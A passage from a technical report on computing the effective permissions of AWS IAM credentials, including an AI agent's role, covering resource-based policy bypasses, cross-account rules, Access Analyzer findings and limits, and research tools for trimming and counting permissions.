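| `GetItem`, `sales-orders` | yes | yes | yes | no |
| `DeleteTable`, `sales-reports` | yes | yes | no | no |
| `DeleteTable`, `sales-archive` | yes | yes | no | no |
| `DeleteTable`, `sales-orders` | yes | no | no | no |
| Pairs | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The session can no longer delete anything, but it can still read two tables that the agent has no reason to read. The session policy narrowed the actions but kept the administrator's wildcard for the tables. If it had named `sales-reports` instead, the effective permissions would have matched the intended use.

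Applying the two limits in the opposite order also leaves 3 pairs. The session policy reduces the count from 6 to 3, and the organisation's policy then removes nothing. The organisation's policy still matters when a session of the same role starts without a session policy. That session has 5 pairs, because the organisation's policy removes the deletion of `sales-orders`.

The wildcard also covers new tables, so creating one called `sales-forecast` would raise the three totals from 6 to 8, 5 to 7 and 3 to 4, while the intended use would stay at 1.

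The organisation's policy could be an SCP or an RCP. AWS (2026) announced on 12 February that RCPs now cover DynamoDB. Either type gives the same result for `report-agent` if the role and the tables are in member accounts. But if another company's role has access to `sales-orders`, an RCP would stop it from deleting the table and an SCP wouldn't.

### Resource-based policies that bypass a limit

The formula above is approximate because a resource-based policy can grant access that the permissions boundary or session policy doesn't allow. Whether it does depends on how the resource-based policy names the principal.

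The documentation describes this behaviour as a list of special cases. *Diving Deeply into IAM Policy Evaluation* (Dahan, 2022) reports a simpler explanation that Matt Luttrell and Dan Peebles of AWS presented at a company conference that year. A session of a role makes requests, rather than the role itself, and AWS evaluates that session as a chain of four principals: the account, the role, a "boundary principal" that exists only inside the evaluation, and the session. The identity-based policy belongs to the role, the permissions boundary to the boundary principal, and the session policy to the session.

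If the resource has no policy, every policy in the chain must allow the request. If the resource's policy allows one of the four principals, AWS needs an allow only from the policies that come after that principal in the chain and from the organisation's policies. A grant to the account therefore still requires the identity-based policy, the boundary and the session policy to allow the request. A grant to the role removes the need for an allow from the identity-based policy, but the boundary and the session policy must still allow the request. A grant to the session removes the need for an allow from any of the three.

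The approximate formula then becomes

E = (((I ∪ R_role) ∩ B ∩ S) ∪ R_session) ∩ O \ D,

where R_role contains the pairs that the resource's policy grants to the role by name and R_session those that it grants directly to the session. A grant to the account adds nothing by itself, so it doesn't appear in the formula.

Suppose somebody attaches a policy to `sales-archive` that allows `PutItem`, the action for writing an entry. The role's own policy doesn't mention this action. The agent's count depends on the principal in the new policy.

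| Who may write to `sales-archive` under its policy | Pairs without a session policy | Pairs with the session policy |
|---|---|---|
| nobody (the table has no policy) | 5 | 3 |
| the account | 5 | 3 |
| the role `report-agent` | 6 | 3 |
| the session `report-agent/nightly` | 6 | 4 |
| everyone, on condition that the caller's role is `report-agent` | 6 | 4 |

In the last two rows, the agent can write to the archive even though its session policy allows only reading. (The fourth row assumes the agent's session is named `nightly`.) The last row shows the easier mistake to make. Its policy has an asterisk in the principal field and restricts access with a condition on `aws:PrincipalArn`, the key that identifies the caller's role. The asterisk matches all four principals in the chain, including the session, so no later policy has to allow the request. The policy would have had no effect on the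 agent if it had named the account in the principal field and kept the same condition. AWS confirms that boundaries and session policies don't limit a grant written with the asterisk and this condition.

A session policy therefore restricts a credential to the permissions it lists only if no resource in the account grants access directly to the session or to everyone. An analyst who relies on a session policy to contain an agent needs to check the resource-based policies for such grants.

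Deny statements don't have this weakness, because AWS looks for them in every applicable policy, whoever the resource's policy names. AWS's documentation on boundaries shows the contrast with a user named Nikhil. His boundary explicitly denies access to a bucket of logs, and it doesn't mention Secrets Manager, a service that stores passwords and keys. If somebody adds a policy to the logs bucket that lets Nikhil write to it, he still can't. But if somebody adds a policy to a stored secret that lets him read it, he can, because the boundary only fails to allow the action and doesn't deny it. (A user with long-term keys normally has no session, so a grant that names the user works like a grant to a session.)

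### Services with stricter rules

A grant in an identity-based policy is not enough to use an encryption key in AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) or to assume a role. Dahan points out that a role with the AdministratorAccess policy, which allows every action on every resource, can't use a key unless the key's own policy permits it. A principal can assume a role only if the role's trust policy explicitly allows that principal. AWS adds that other services may have similar requirements, so an analyst has to consult each service's documentation.

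A key's policy can also grant access to principals whose own policies don't mention encryption. For example, AWS manages a key for Lambda, its service for running short programs. The key's policy allows any caller in the customer's account to encrypt and decrypt with the key, provided the request comes through Lambda. An analyst who read only the identity-based policies would conclude that many of these callers have no access to any key.

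A single call may also need several allowed pairs of action and resource. Starting a virtual machine with `ec2:RunInstances` involves a machine image, a network interface, a disk and a subnet, among other resources. AWS evaluates the action separately for each resource, and the call fails if any evaluation fails. In Dahan's example, an administrator allows `RunInstances` on all resources if the machine type is `t3.small`. A `t3.small` machine meets the condition, but a subnet has no machine type, so its evaluation fails and nobody can start a machine. A list of allowed pairs would still include `RunInstances` on small machines. The list would therefore overstate the credential's reach, which is the safer error when bounding it.

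### Requests between accounts

When the principal and the resource belong to different accounts, AWS evaluates the request once in the principal's account, which it calls the trusted account, and once in the resource's account, the trusting account. Both evaluations must allow the request, so the effective permissions are the intersection of what the two accounts allow, not the union. Dahan adds that this holds whichever principal the resource's policy names, so the bypasses described above work only within one account.

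AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic* illustrates this with Carlos, a developer who uses a role called Demo in one account to work with a production bucket in another. Demo's policy allows every storage action with "Object" in its name on the files in that bucket, including deleting them. The bucket's policy lets Demo only read, write, replicate and restore files. Because both policies must allow an action when the role and bucket are in different accounts, Carlos can save a file but can't delete one. If the bucket were in Demo's account, the role's policy would be enough, and he could delete every file in it.

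If the three sales tables belonged to a different account and had no policies of their own, the same change of rule would reduce the `report-agent` role's pairs from 6 to 0.

The owner of a resource can open it to another account in several ways that differ in reach. A policy that names a specific role admits only that role. A policy that names the whole account lets that account's administrators give access to any of their users and roles, so the set of people and programs with access can change while the owner's policy stays the same. A policy can also name the account and add a condition on the role's name. This limits access to one role, but if that role is deleted, somebody in the other account can create a new one with the same name and gain access.

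### Why separate answers about each policy are not enough

Zelkova turns a single policy into a formula. Barnett and colleagues show that running it on each policy separately and combining the results fails even for two policies. They consider three cases in which a role called Ace in account 111 tries to read a file from a bucket called Photo in account 222.

| Case | Ace's policy allows the request | Photo's policy allows Ace by name | Photo's policy allows account 111 | AWS's decision |
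|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | yes | denied |
| B | yes | no | no | denied |
| C | yes | no | yes | allowed |

In case A, the request fails because the bucket's owner trusts account 111 but nobody in that account has granted Ace access. In case B, it fails because Ace's administrator has granted access to a bucket whose owner never agreed. In case C, the request succeeds because the owner trusts the account and the account's administrator has granted Ace access.

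Suppose an analyst uses Zelkova to check, in each case, whether Ace's policy allows the request and whether Photo's policy does. In case C, Ace's policy allows it but Photo's doesn't, because Photo's policy contains the principal `111` and the request comes from `111/Ace`, which is a different string. The two answers are the same in case B. But AWS denies the request in case B and allows it in case C, so no rule based only on these answers can be right in both. If the analyst requires both policies to allow the request, the analysis misses the access in case C. If one is enough, it reports access in case B that doesn't exist.

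Suppose a role and a bucket are in the same AWS account, and the bucket's policy allows the role's request. AWS refuses the request if the role's own policy explicitly denies it, but allows it if the role's policy doesn't cover it. Checking only whether the role's policy allows the request gives "no" in both cases, so any model of how the policies combine needs three possible outcomes for each policy: allowed, explicitly denied, and not covered.

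### A model that includes delegation

Barnett and colleagues built a tool called IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer that reuses Zelkova's formulas but adds what the separate answers leave out. The main addition is delegation, the passing of access from an account to the roles and users in it. To represent it, the tool evaluates the bucket's policy twice, once with Ace as the principal and once with account 111. If no policy explicitly denies the request, the rule for Ace and Photo is

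allowed = I(Ace) ∧ (R(Ace) ∨ R(111)),

where I is the formula of Ace's policy and R the formula of Photo's policy. In case C, I(Ace) and R(111) are true, so the request passes. In case A, I(Ace) is false. In case B, both R(Ace) and R(111) are false.

The tool also supports the longer chain needed for a temporary role session, from the account to the role to the session. It records what kind of principal makes each request, because the rule for passing on access depends on the kind of principal.

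The parts must also refer to the same request. Suppose Ace's policy allows reading only files whose names begin with `Photo/2024/`, while the bucket's policy allows reading only those that begin with `Photo/2025/`. A solver that checks each policy separately can find a file that satisfies each one, but no single file satisfies both. The tool therefore joins the formulas with shared variables for the action and the resource before running the solver.

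The researchers wrote the combining rules in a small programming language designed for this purpose, so that each line of the model corresponds to a line of AWS's authorisation engine. Translating the engine's code directly into logic would have produced formulas that were hard for both people and solvers to analyze, because the code is built for speed and handles about a billion decisions per second. The researchers also didn't work from the public documentation, because it is too general to compare with the code.

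### Testing the model against the engine and the documentation

The researchers also used the roughly 1,500 test cases mentioned in the previous section to check the documentation. They turned AWS's published description of the rules into a simple program by hand, then compared the decisions of that program, the model and the engine's actual code.

Random policies and requests rarely make useful cases, because most have nothing to do with each other. The researchers instead varied only what could affect how the policies combine. The cases cover the possible combinations of policy types and, for each policy, whether it allows, explicitly denies or doesn't mention each principal in question.

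The model's results matched the engine's every time, but those of the program based on the documentation differed from the engine's in two kinds of case. Barnett and colleagues describe only one of these, which concerns permissions boundaries and `NotPrincipal`, a field that makes a statement apply to everyone except the principals it lists. AWS has since changed the documentation.

Suppose a bucket's policy denies everything to everyone except the role MyRole. When MyRole makes a request, AWS checks all four principals in the chain. The account, the boundary principal and the session are not MyRole, so the deny statement matches. The policy's author can add the account and the session to the list of exceptions, but a policy can't name the boundary principal, so a role with a permissions boundary is still denied access. AWS now warns against combining this kind of deny statement with a permissions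 boundary and recommends a condition on `aws:PrincipalArn` instead. Somebody who followed the older description would probably have overestimated the role's access.

In an allow statement, the same field can open a bucket to almost everybody, as in the previous section's example. Dahan adds that the statement also allows the role it is meant to exclude, because the role's session isn't on the list of exceptions.

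The tests are good evidence, though not proof, that the model combines policies as the engine does. AWS doesn't publish the engine's code, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison line by line, but they can send requests to AWS and check the results against their own models.

### Speed and use

The tool's median response time on a million randomly chosen requests was 182 milliseconds, and it answered 99% within 349 milliseconds. A company could therefore run such a check each time it issues a credential without a noticeable delay.

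Barnett and colleagues also compared the tool with older custom code that the developers of a security application inside Amazon had written to merge identity-based policies and SCPs into one policy for Zelkova. Both methods gave the same answers on all 3,819 requests from the application, and the new tool was about 100 milliseconds slower on average. Careful custom code was therefore adequate for these two policy types, which don't involve delegation from a resource. The developers switched to the new tool anyway, because the tests against the engine gave them more confidence and because they could then include resource-based policies.

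That application lists every principal that can reach particularly sensitive customer data. Another team inside Amazon runs the tool before changing an SCP, to check that the change neither permits forbidden access nor blocks access that an application needs. A third team uses it to check whether an automated setup in a customer's account will succeed before starting the setup. At the time of the paper, the tool was an internal AWS service that handled about two million requests a week, and its developers were working on versions for customers.

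### Azure and Google Cloud

AWS's formula doesn't apply to other providers, which combine policies differently. In Azure, Microsoft's cloud, an administrator grants access by assigning a role to a user, group or program at a given scope. An Azure role is a named collection of permissions, unlike an AWS role, which is an identity. Journey of the Geek's *Azure Authorization* gives the hierarchy of scopes as tenant root, management group, subscription, resource group and resource. An assignment at one scope also applies to everything below it.

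According to Microsoft, when a request arrives, Azure collects all the role assignments and deny assignments that apply to the resource. If a deny assignment applies, Azure blocks the request. Otherwise, it finds the roles the user holds for that resource, directly or through groups (including nested groups), and checks whether any of those roles permits the action.

In Azure, a user's permissions are the sum of their role assignments. Philip (2022), in *azure RBAC*, gives the example of a user who has the Contributor role, which permits changes, on a whole subscription and the Reader role on one resource group within it. The Reader role has no effect and doesn't make that resource group read-only, because the user is already a contributor everywhere in the subscription. To compute reach in Azure, an analyst therefore has to collect assignments from every level above a resource, since a narrow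 role close to the resource is little guide to what a credential can do there.

Google Cloud also passes grants down a hierarchy, from the organisation through folders and projects to individual resources. Its allow policies grant roles to principals, and its deny policies block particular permissions regardless of the principal's roles. A third type, the principal access boundary policy, limits which resources a principal is eligible to access but grants no access itself. AWS's permissions boundary has a similar name, but it is an ordinary policy document that can list both actions and resources, while the Google policy defines its limit by resources. A Google boundary could confine `report-agent` to one project, but stopping the agent from deleting tables it can read there would require narrower roles or a deny policy.

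## What AWS IAM Access Analyzer reports

A solver such as Zelkova gives yes-or-no answers, so its user has to know which question to ask. Many administrators would rather see a list of everyone who can reach a bucket and judge each entry. IAM Access Analyzer, which AWS launched on 2 December 2019, produces such lists by running Zelkova many times on the same policy. AWS calls each entry a finding.

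### Turning answers into a list

*Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, by Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, describes the algorithm that builds the list of findings. Every request that the policy allows must match at least one finding, so an administrator who approves every finding has approved the whole policy. The findings should also be specific, because the single finding "everybody has access" would match every request under any policy, and there should be few enough of them to read.

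In one example, a policy for a single resource makes access depend on the caller's organisation and the private network the request comes from.

```
Allow  if the network is vpc-a or vpc-b
Allow  if the organisation is o-2
Deny   if the network is vpc-b and the organisation is not o-1
```

A program can't test every possible request, but this policy names only two networks and two organisations and treats all others alike. That leaves three cases for the network and three for the organisation, which give nine combinations, and one solver query is enough to check each.

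| Network | o-1 | o-2 | Any other organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| vpc-a | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| vpc-b | allowed | denied | denied |
| any other network | denied | allowed | denied |

This technique is predicate abstraction, where a predicate is a true-or-false statement such as "the network is vpc-a". Turning each allowed cell into a finding gives five correct findings, but that is more than necessary because "the network is vpc-a" covers the whole first row. The number of cells also multiplies with every extra field, so ten fields with three cases each would need 59,049 queries.

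Stratified predicate abstraction avoids most of this work by starting with the broadest statement and narrowing it only where necessary. For each candidate statement, the solver searches for an allowed request that matches the candidate but none of the narrower statements under it. If such a request exists, the candidate becomes a finding, because narrower statements would miss that request. Otherwise the algorithm replaces the candidate with narrower ones, leaving out any that an existing finding covers. In the table below, "other" means a network or organisation that the policy doesn't name.

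| Candidate | Request the solver looks for | Allowed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| any network, any organisation | other network, other organisation | no | narrow |
| vpc-a, any organisation | vpc-a, other organisation | yes | finding |
| vpc-b, any organisation | vpc-b, other organisation | no | narrow |
| any network, o-1 | other network, o-1 | no | narrow |
| any network, o-2 | other network, o-2 | yes | finding |
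| vpc-b, o-1 | vpc-b, o-1 | yes | finding |

After six queries, the list has three findings. Access is open to requests from vpc-a, to callers from o-2, and to callers from o-1 who use vpc-b. The algorithm does not have to check vpc-b with o-2, because the finding for o-2 already covers that combination.

But the policy denies that combination, as the first table shows. Backes and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the o-2 finding includes some requests that the policy denies. Together, the findings cover every allowed request but can also cover some denied ones, so someone who reads them as exact may overestimate the access.

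The researchers prove that the algorithm's findings always cover every request the policy allows and that no finding is redundant. They also prove that each finding contains at least one allowed request that no narrower available statement would match. The available statements come from the values written in the policy. Two statements about the same field must either nest, as a user does inside an account, or not overlap.

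### How short the lists are

To test the algorithm, Backes and colleagues drew 1,387 policies at random from a collection of policies in use. They kept the 165 with at least ten possible findings because they wanted difficult cases. These policies ranged from 56 to 810 lines, with a median of 91.

The algorithm took less than 430 milliseconds per finding on every policy except one, which took 2,267 milliseconds. For 85% of the policies, it returned at most half of the possible findings, and for 64%, at most a fifth. It had to run queries for 22% of the possible findings on the median policy, and for all of them on 15% of the policies.

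These ratios compare each list with its own search space because the researchers knew of no other method for the same problem. A low ratio can still mean a long list, since a policy with 1,000 possible findings and a ratio of 0.2 would give an administrator 200 entries to review. The evaluation also didn't measure whether people judge a policy more accurately from the findings than from the policy itself.

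### Three kinds of finding

Access Analyzer at first reported only access from outside a company. It now also reports access from inside the company and access that nobody uses. For external and internal access, the administrator chooses a zone of trust, which is either one account or a whole organisation. The table summarises AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* and related pages on each kind of access.

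| | External access | Internal access | Unused access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a finding reports | a principal outside the zone can reach a resource inside it | a user or role inside the zone can reach a selected resource | a role, key, password or permission had no use in a chosen period |
| Data used | policies and sharing settings of resources | resource-based, identity-based and limiting policies together | identity-based policies and records of last use |
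| Coverage | 15 resource types | 6 resource types | users and roles |
| Usual delay after a change | up to about 30 minutes | up to 24 hours | until the next scan after the chosen period |
| Separate analyzer for each region | yes | yes | no |

A region is a geographical area where AWS runs data centres. If a company turns on external analysis in only one region, it gets no findings for buckets in other regions.

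### External access

External findings describe access that a resource's owner permits, whether or not anyone has used it. According to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, the analyzer doesn't read access logs and has no information about the users, roles or organisation-wide policies of an outside account. If a bucket's policy allows access from account 111122223333, a finding appears even if that account has no users. A request between accounts needs permission from both accounts, so an external finding may describe access that no outsider can yet use.

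In the rare cases where the analyzer can't fully determine whether a statement grants outside access, it "errs on the side of declaring a false positive finding". AWS says this is to minimise missed access. The analyzer also considers only certain condition keys, mainly those that outside users can't directly influence. Ignoring a condition on an allow statement can only widen the reported access, so this choice also favours false positives over missed access.

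That preference does not help with access the analyzer doesn't examine. Findings leave out AWS's own services and internal service accounts. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer supported resource types for external and internal access* lists further gaps for some resource types. For Lambda, the analyzer reports access granted by a policy on a function but not by a policy on one of its aliases or specific versions. For RDS, AWS's relational database service, it reports on snapshots (stored copies of a database) but not on access configured on the database itself.

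Access Analyzer normally produces a finding within about 30 minutes of a new bucket policy, but a change to a resource control policy doesn't trigger a new scan, so its effect can take up to 24 hours to appear. Every six hours, the analyzer checks the account-wide setting that blocks public access to buckets. For hours after an administrator changes that setting, the findings may still list a bucket that is no longer public or omit one that now is.

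When the analyzer can't complete an analysis, it produces an error finding. AWS gives the example of an encryption key whose policy allows only a role named Admin. The analyzer can't read that policy, so it reports "access denied" instead of a list of principals. An error finding shows the administrator that something is missing, but the analyzer produces no finding for resource types it doesn't cover.

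Administrators can also hide findings with an archive rule, which automatically removes matching findings from the active list, for example all findings for a bucket that the company often shares. If the bucket later becomes public, the rule will hide that finding too, unless it has a criterion that excludes public access. For access from other accounts, Security Hub, AWS's dashboard for security problems, shows only one outside principal per resource at a time, and the next appears after someone resolves the first.

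### Internal access

In June 2025, AWS added findings for the company's own users and roles. An administrator selects resources, and the analyzer lists who inside the organisation can reach them, with the allowed actions and conditions. This requires combining policies as the previous section described. The analyzer evaluates resource-based and identity-based policies, permissions boundaries, and both types of organisation-wide control policy. (The page on supported resource types says that both analyzers read only resource-based policies, but this conflicts with AWS's other descriptions of the internal one.)

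Internal findings cover ordinary storage buckets, directory buckets, DynamoDB tables and their streams of changes, and two types of RDS snapshot. Unlike external findings, they don't cover roles, encryption keys or stored secrets. Neither analyzer covers virtual disks, though the external one covers snapshots of them. If PocketOS had kept its database on an AWS disk, neither analyzer would have listed the identities that could delete the disk.

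The first scan takes minutes or hours, and later scans run every 24 hours. If a developer gives an agent's role access to a sensitive table in the morning, the agent could use that access all day before a finding appears. An administrator can monitor every supported resource in an account, including those created later, or list individual resources by exact name. Storage must be listed by whole bucket, so an administrator can't monitor a single folder separately.

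The analyzer produces no internal findings for organisations with more than 70,000 users and roles. If more than 3,000 principals can reach one resource, it returns an error instead of their names. The error is a useful sign that access is very broad, and AWS recommends restricting the resource. But the administrator has to find out by other means whether a particular agent has access.

AWS doesn't say whether the analysis behind internal findings also errs toward false alarms rather than misses in unclear cases. Access Analyzer does produce error findings for individual principal-resource pairs, so a program that reads the results should treat such a pair as undecided, not as "no access".

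### Unused access

The unused access analyzer compares permissions with records of when each role or user last used them. The administrator sets a tracking period of 1 to 365 days. If the period is 90 days, AWS evaluates only permissions that are at least 90 days old, so a wildcard permission that someone attached to an agent's role last week produces no finding yet.

The analyzer determines what a role may do from its identity-based policies, so it doesn't count access granted only by a bucket's own policy. It can detect whether a role has used any given AWS service, but it tracks individual actions for only some services. It doesn't analyse service-linked roles, and administrators can exclude accounts, or users and roles with particular tags.

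### Checks before deployment

Findings describe policies already in force. Developers can also run AWS's custom policy checks on a draft. The 2023 announcement mentioned earlier introduced the comparison of an old and a new policy, along with a check for named actions. AWS (2024) added checks for public access and for access to critical resources. Companies can run all of these checks automatically whenever a developer submits a policy, and hold back any policy that fails.

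AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* gives the commands for three checks.

| Check | Input | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| `CheckNoNewAccess` | an updated policy and an existing one | the update allows nothing that the existing policy doesn't |
| `CheckAccessNotGranted` | a policy and the access to rule out | the policy doesn't grant that access |
| `CheckNoPublicAccess` | a resource's policy and the resource type | the policy doesn't make such a resource public |

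AWS's security blog demonstrates the first check with two policies that grant the same actions, but the new policy drops a condition. The check returns FAIL because the new policy allows requests that the condition excluded, a difference that comparing only the lists of actions would miss.

Passing *CheckNoNewAccess* proves little if the existing policy was already too broad. The `report-agent` role from the previous section can delete tables because its policy contains a wildcard. If a developer edits that policy without adding access, the new version passes and the role can still delete tables. The check can instead compare the new version with a narrower reference policy. If the reference allows only `GetItem` on `sales-reports`, which is the role's intended use, a pass proves that the new version grants nothing more. The current policy would fail this comparison because it also allows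 the role to delete tables.

Even this result covers only one policy document. The role might have a second policy, or a table's own policy might grant it access. To prove that `report-agent` can't delete a table, an analyst has to rule out the deletion in every identity-based policy of the role and in every table's policy, or find a limiting policy that denies the action. Likewise, a failed check doesn't prove that the role can perform the action, since a permissions boundary or an organisation-wide policy may still block it.

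A resource can pass the public-access check and still be accessible from outside the company. AWS's sample finding for a bucket that one outside account can read marks the access as not public, so a policy like this should pass the check, although the external analyzer would report it. The check also doesn't cover later changes, so a developer can bypass the company's automated checks by editing the policy directly in the AWS console.

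### From findings to one credential's reach

Access Analyzer's external and internal findings show which principals can reach a given resource. Computing a credential's reach means starting from one identity and finding every resource it can access. In a table with a row for each identity, a column for each resource, and the allowed actions in the cells, Access Analyzer fills in selected columns, and a credential's direct reach is one complete row.

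Collecting the findings that name one principal therefore recovers part of its row. If the company selects all three sales tables for internal analysis, the findings for `report-agent` should show the role's five effective pairs. The agent's session has only three of those pairs, but AWS doesn't list session policies among the policies the analyzer evaluates, so an analyst has to apply the session policy's limit separately.

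Now suppose someone gives the role four more permissions.

| New permission of `report-agent` | Would an internal finding show it? |
|---|---|
| read a DynamoDB table that the company selected | yes, after the next scan |
| read a DynamoDB table that nobody selected | no |
| delete a virtual disk | no |
| read a stored password | no |

An empty result for a principal means only that the analyzer found no access to the selected resources at its last scan. The principal may still be dangerous, because the result may omit its most dangerous permissions.

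AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer filter keys* lists a filter by principal for external findings but not for internal ones. Each internal finding includes its principal, so a program can retrieve all the findings and group them by principal. It should include archived findings, since archiving one doesn't remove the access, and it needs the results from every region the company uses.

A company can filter external findings to list which of its resources are open to a supplier's account. The filter doesn't show what the company's own agents can reach, because the analyzer doesn't report access by principals inside its zone of trust. If `report-agent` can read a supplier's bucket, the finding appears in the supplier's analyzer (if it has one), not in the company's.

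Grouping findings also reveals little of a credential's extended reach. External findings show which outsiders a role's trust policy admits, but internal findings don't cover roles. If `report-agent` can assume a more powerful role in the same account, neither kind of finding connects the two. The powerful role may appear in internal findings for the tables it can delete, but an analyst who searched only for `report-agent` would miss those findings.

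## How entitlement management tools measure excess permissions

Cloud infrastructure entitlement management (CIEM) tools start from a company's identities instead of its resources. They compare each identity's entitlements, or permissions, with the actions it has taken. Many cover several cloud providers, so an administrator can review an AWS role and an Azure user in the same list.

### Subtracting use from permission

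A CIEM tool first collects the identities, policies and activity logs from every cloud account the company connects. It translates them into a common format, which takes some care because providers use terms such as "role" differently. It then computes each identity's effective permissions under the provider's own rules, subtracts those that appear in the logs, and proposes what to remove. Access Analyzer makes a similar comparison, for AWS alone, to produce its unused-access findings.

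If E(*p*) is the set of effective permissions of identity *p*, and U(*p*, *T*) is the set of pairs that *p* used in the past *T* days, the excess is

gap(p, T) = E(p) \ U(p, T).

The `report-agent` role from the earlier example has five effective pairs when its session has no policy. Suppose the agent reads `sales-reports` every night and now also reads `sales-archive` each January for an annual comparison. An administrator who runs the tool in October gets a different answer for each logging period.

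| Effective pair | Used in the past 90 days | Used in the past 365 days |
|---|---|---|
| `GetItem`, `sales-reports` | yes | yes |
| `GetItem`, `sales-archive` | no | yes |
| `GetItem`, `sales-orders` | no | no |
| `DeleteTable`, `sales-reports` | no | no |
| `DeleteTable`, `sales-archive` | no | no |
| Pairs in the gap | 4 | 3 |

With the shorter period, the tool proposes removing access to the archive, which would make the January comparison fail. In both cases the tool only produces a list, so all five pairs stay in the role's reach until somebody changes a policy. Until then, the agent could delete a table even if it has never deleted one.

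Some products condense the gap into a score. Microsoft's Permission Creep Index rated identities from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more unused or excessive permissions. It was part of Entra Permissions Management, a CIEM product that Microsoft stopped selling in April 2025 and retired that October. A score can help an administrator decide which identities to review first, but it doesn't show the worst that each one can do. The simplest index is the share of effective permissions that went unused. For `report-agent`, which didn't use four of its five permissions over 90 days, that is 80%. A role that had used only one of five read permissions would also score 80%, although it couldn't delete anything.

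The gap also depends on how many programs share an identity. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) describes a task-management application with five AWS Lambda functions, which create, list, get, update and delete tasks. The functions share a policy that allows six DynamoDB actions and together use five of them, so a tool that examined the shared permissions would find one unused action. But each function needs only one action, so 25 of the 30 function-action combinations are excess. An attacker who took over the list function could also delete tasks, and the logs would not show the delete permission as unused because another function uses it every day. A company whose AI agents share one role has the same problem.

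### Trimming a policy to fit its logs

*Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes IAM-PolicyRefiner, an AWS tool that uses logs to narrow a policy. In the paper's example, an instructor writes a broad policy for her teaching assistants, holds a practice run of the course, and gives the tool the policy and the requests made during the run.

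| Emma's policy | Refined policy |
|---|---|
| list the bucket `plclass`, any folder | list only folders under `fall/` |
| `s3:Get*` on `plclass/*` | `s3:GetObject` on `plclass/fall/*` |
| `s3:Put*` on `plclass/*` | `s3:PutObject` on `plclass/fall/grade/*` |
| `kms:*` on `instance645:*`, from any address | `kms:Encrypt` and `kms:Decrypt` on one key, from 10.226.0.0/16 |

The tool keeps the structure of the original policy and narrows each field as far as it can while still allowing every logged request. The refined policy therefore allows some requests that nobody made, such as reading a file in an unused folder under `fall/`. A policy that allowed only the logged requests would block a student from submitting a file with a new name.

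The researchers tested the tool on 11 roles from four AWS accounts that colleagues volunteered, with three months of logs for each role. It removed about 76% of the allowed actions on average. The largest cut was from 235 actions to 2, and the smallest was from 7 to 4. The tool also narrowed or removed about 88% of the resource entries. Eleven roles from inside Amazon are too few to estimate how many excess permissions other companies have, but they show that large cuts are possible without blocking any logged request.

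A second version of the tool turns a list of unused actions into a new deny statement. At first, it looked for one pattern that covered them all. If the actions came from two services, their names had no common beginning, so the only pattern that fit was an asterisk, which denies everything. The tool proposed this for all six roles in the test. After the researchers let it list action names separately, it reduced the allowed actions by about 57% on average.

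### Why unused doesn't mean unneeded

D'Antoni and colleagues tested how much history IAM-PolicyRefiner needs by giving it only the first part of each role's log and checking the refined policy against all the requests in the full log. With the first 5% of the requests, six of the 11 refined policies already allowed every request. But one role's policy, refined from the first 10% of its log, allowed only 62% of the requests. The roles that needed more history had created resources or written data early in the log, and only later deleted the resources or moved the data elsewhere. With the first half of the log, all 11 policies allowed every request.

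This result supports using a log of a month or two for routine work, but the test couldn't detect needs that arise less than once in three months, such as annual reports and disaster recovery. A company might go years without restoring a backup, and if a tool had removed the permission to do so, the restore would fail when the company needed it. Removing a permission to delete backups does much less harm, because somebody who needs it can ask for it. An administrator therefore has to consider what each unused permission is for, which the logs don't show.

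The logs may also be incomplete. By default, CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, doesn't record reads of files in a bucket or entries in a DynamoDB table. The nightly `GetItem` calls by `report-agent` would then not be logged, and a tool that treated unlogged permissions as unused would put all five pairs in the gap, including the one the agent needs most. Yeboah-Duako and Datta add that log-based methods miss code that didn't run during the logging period.

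Use doesn't prove need either. IAM-PolicyRefiner assumes that the logs contain no malicious requests, and it would keep the permission for any request that an attacker or a mistaken agent had made. If Railway had run such a tool on the PocketOS token the day after the deletion, the tool would have counted `volumeDelete` as used and kept it.

### Counting the requests that a policy allows

A new agent has no logs, so its excess permissions have to be measured another way. *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies* (Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues, 2022) proposes counting the requests that a policy allows. Its open-source tool, Quacky, turns a policy into a formula much as Zelkova does, but passes it to a model counter, which counts the formula's solutions instead of looking for one.

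If *D* is the set of all possible requests and Allow(*P*) is the set that policy *P* allows, the permissiveness of *P* is |Allow(*P*)|. Dividing this by |*D*| gives the probability that the policy allows a request chosen at random. Quacky compares two policies by counting the requests that each policy allows and the other doesn't, which are the solutions of P₁ ∧ ¬P₂ and of P₂ ∧ ¬P₁. An SMT solver can only show whether such requests exist.

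Because resource names are free text, the count is finite only if names have a maximum length. Eiers and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of the permissions in the Capital One breach, in which an attacker gained access to an AWS role and downloaded files from the bank's buckets. They assume names of up to 20 characters and an alphabet of 66 (the letters, the digits and four symbols). A policy that allows reading every resource then covers

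66⁰ + 66¹ + … + 66²⁰ ≈ 2.50 × 10³⁶ names.

Restricting the policy to files in a bucket called `firewall` fixes the first nine characters, `firewall/`, and leaves up to 11 free:

66⁰ + 66¹ + … + 66¹¹ ≈ 1.05 × 10²⁰ names.

A third policy names two files in that bucket, so it covers two. The three policies are in the right order, but the first two numbers depend heavily on the assumed name length. Allowing names of 21 characters would make both numbers about 66 times as large without adding a file to any bucket.

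A mistake by AWS in December 2021 shows how much a count of permissions can differ from the possible loss. AWS widened a policy for its automated customer support systems and accidentally included `s3:GetObject`, which allows reading the contents of files. Yeboah-Duako and Datta note that AWS had meant to give these systems only metadata, or information about the files. A bot published the change, several people raised concerns, and AWS removed the action. Eiers and colleagues counted the requests allowed by simplified forms of the three versions of the policy.

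| Version of the support policy | Actions | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| before the change | 24 | 4.09 × 10¹³⁸ |
| with `s3:GetObject` by mistake | 47 | 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵ |
| after the correction | 46 | 1.78 × 10²⁰⁵ |

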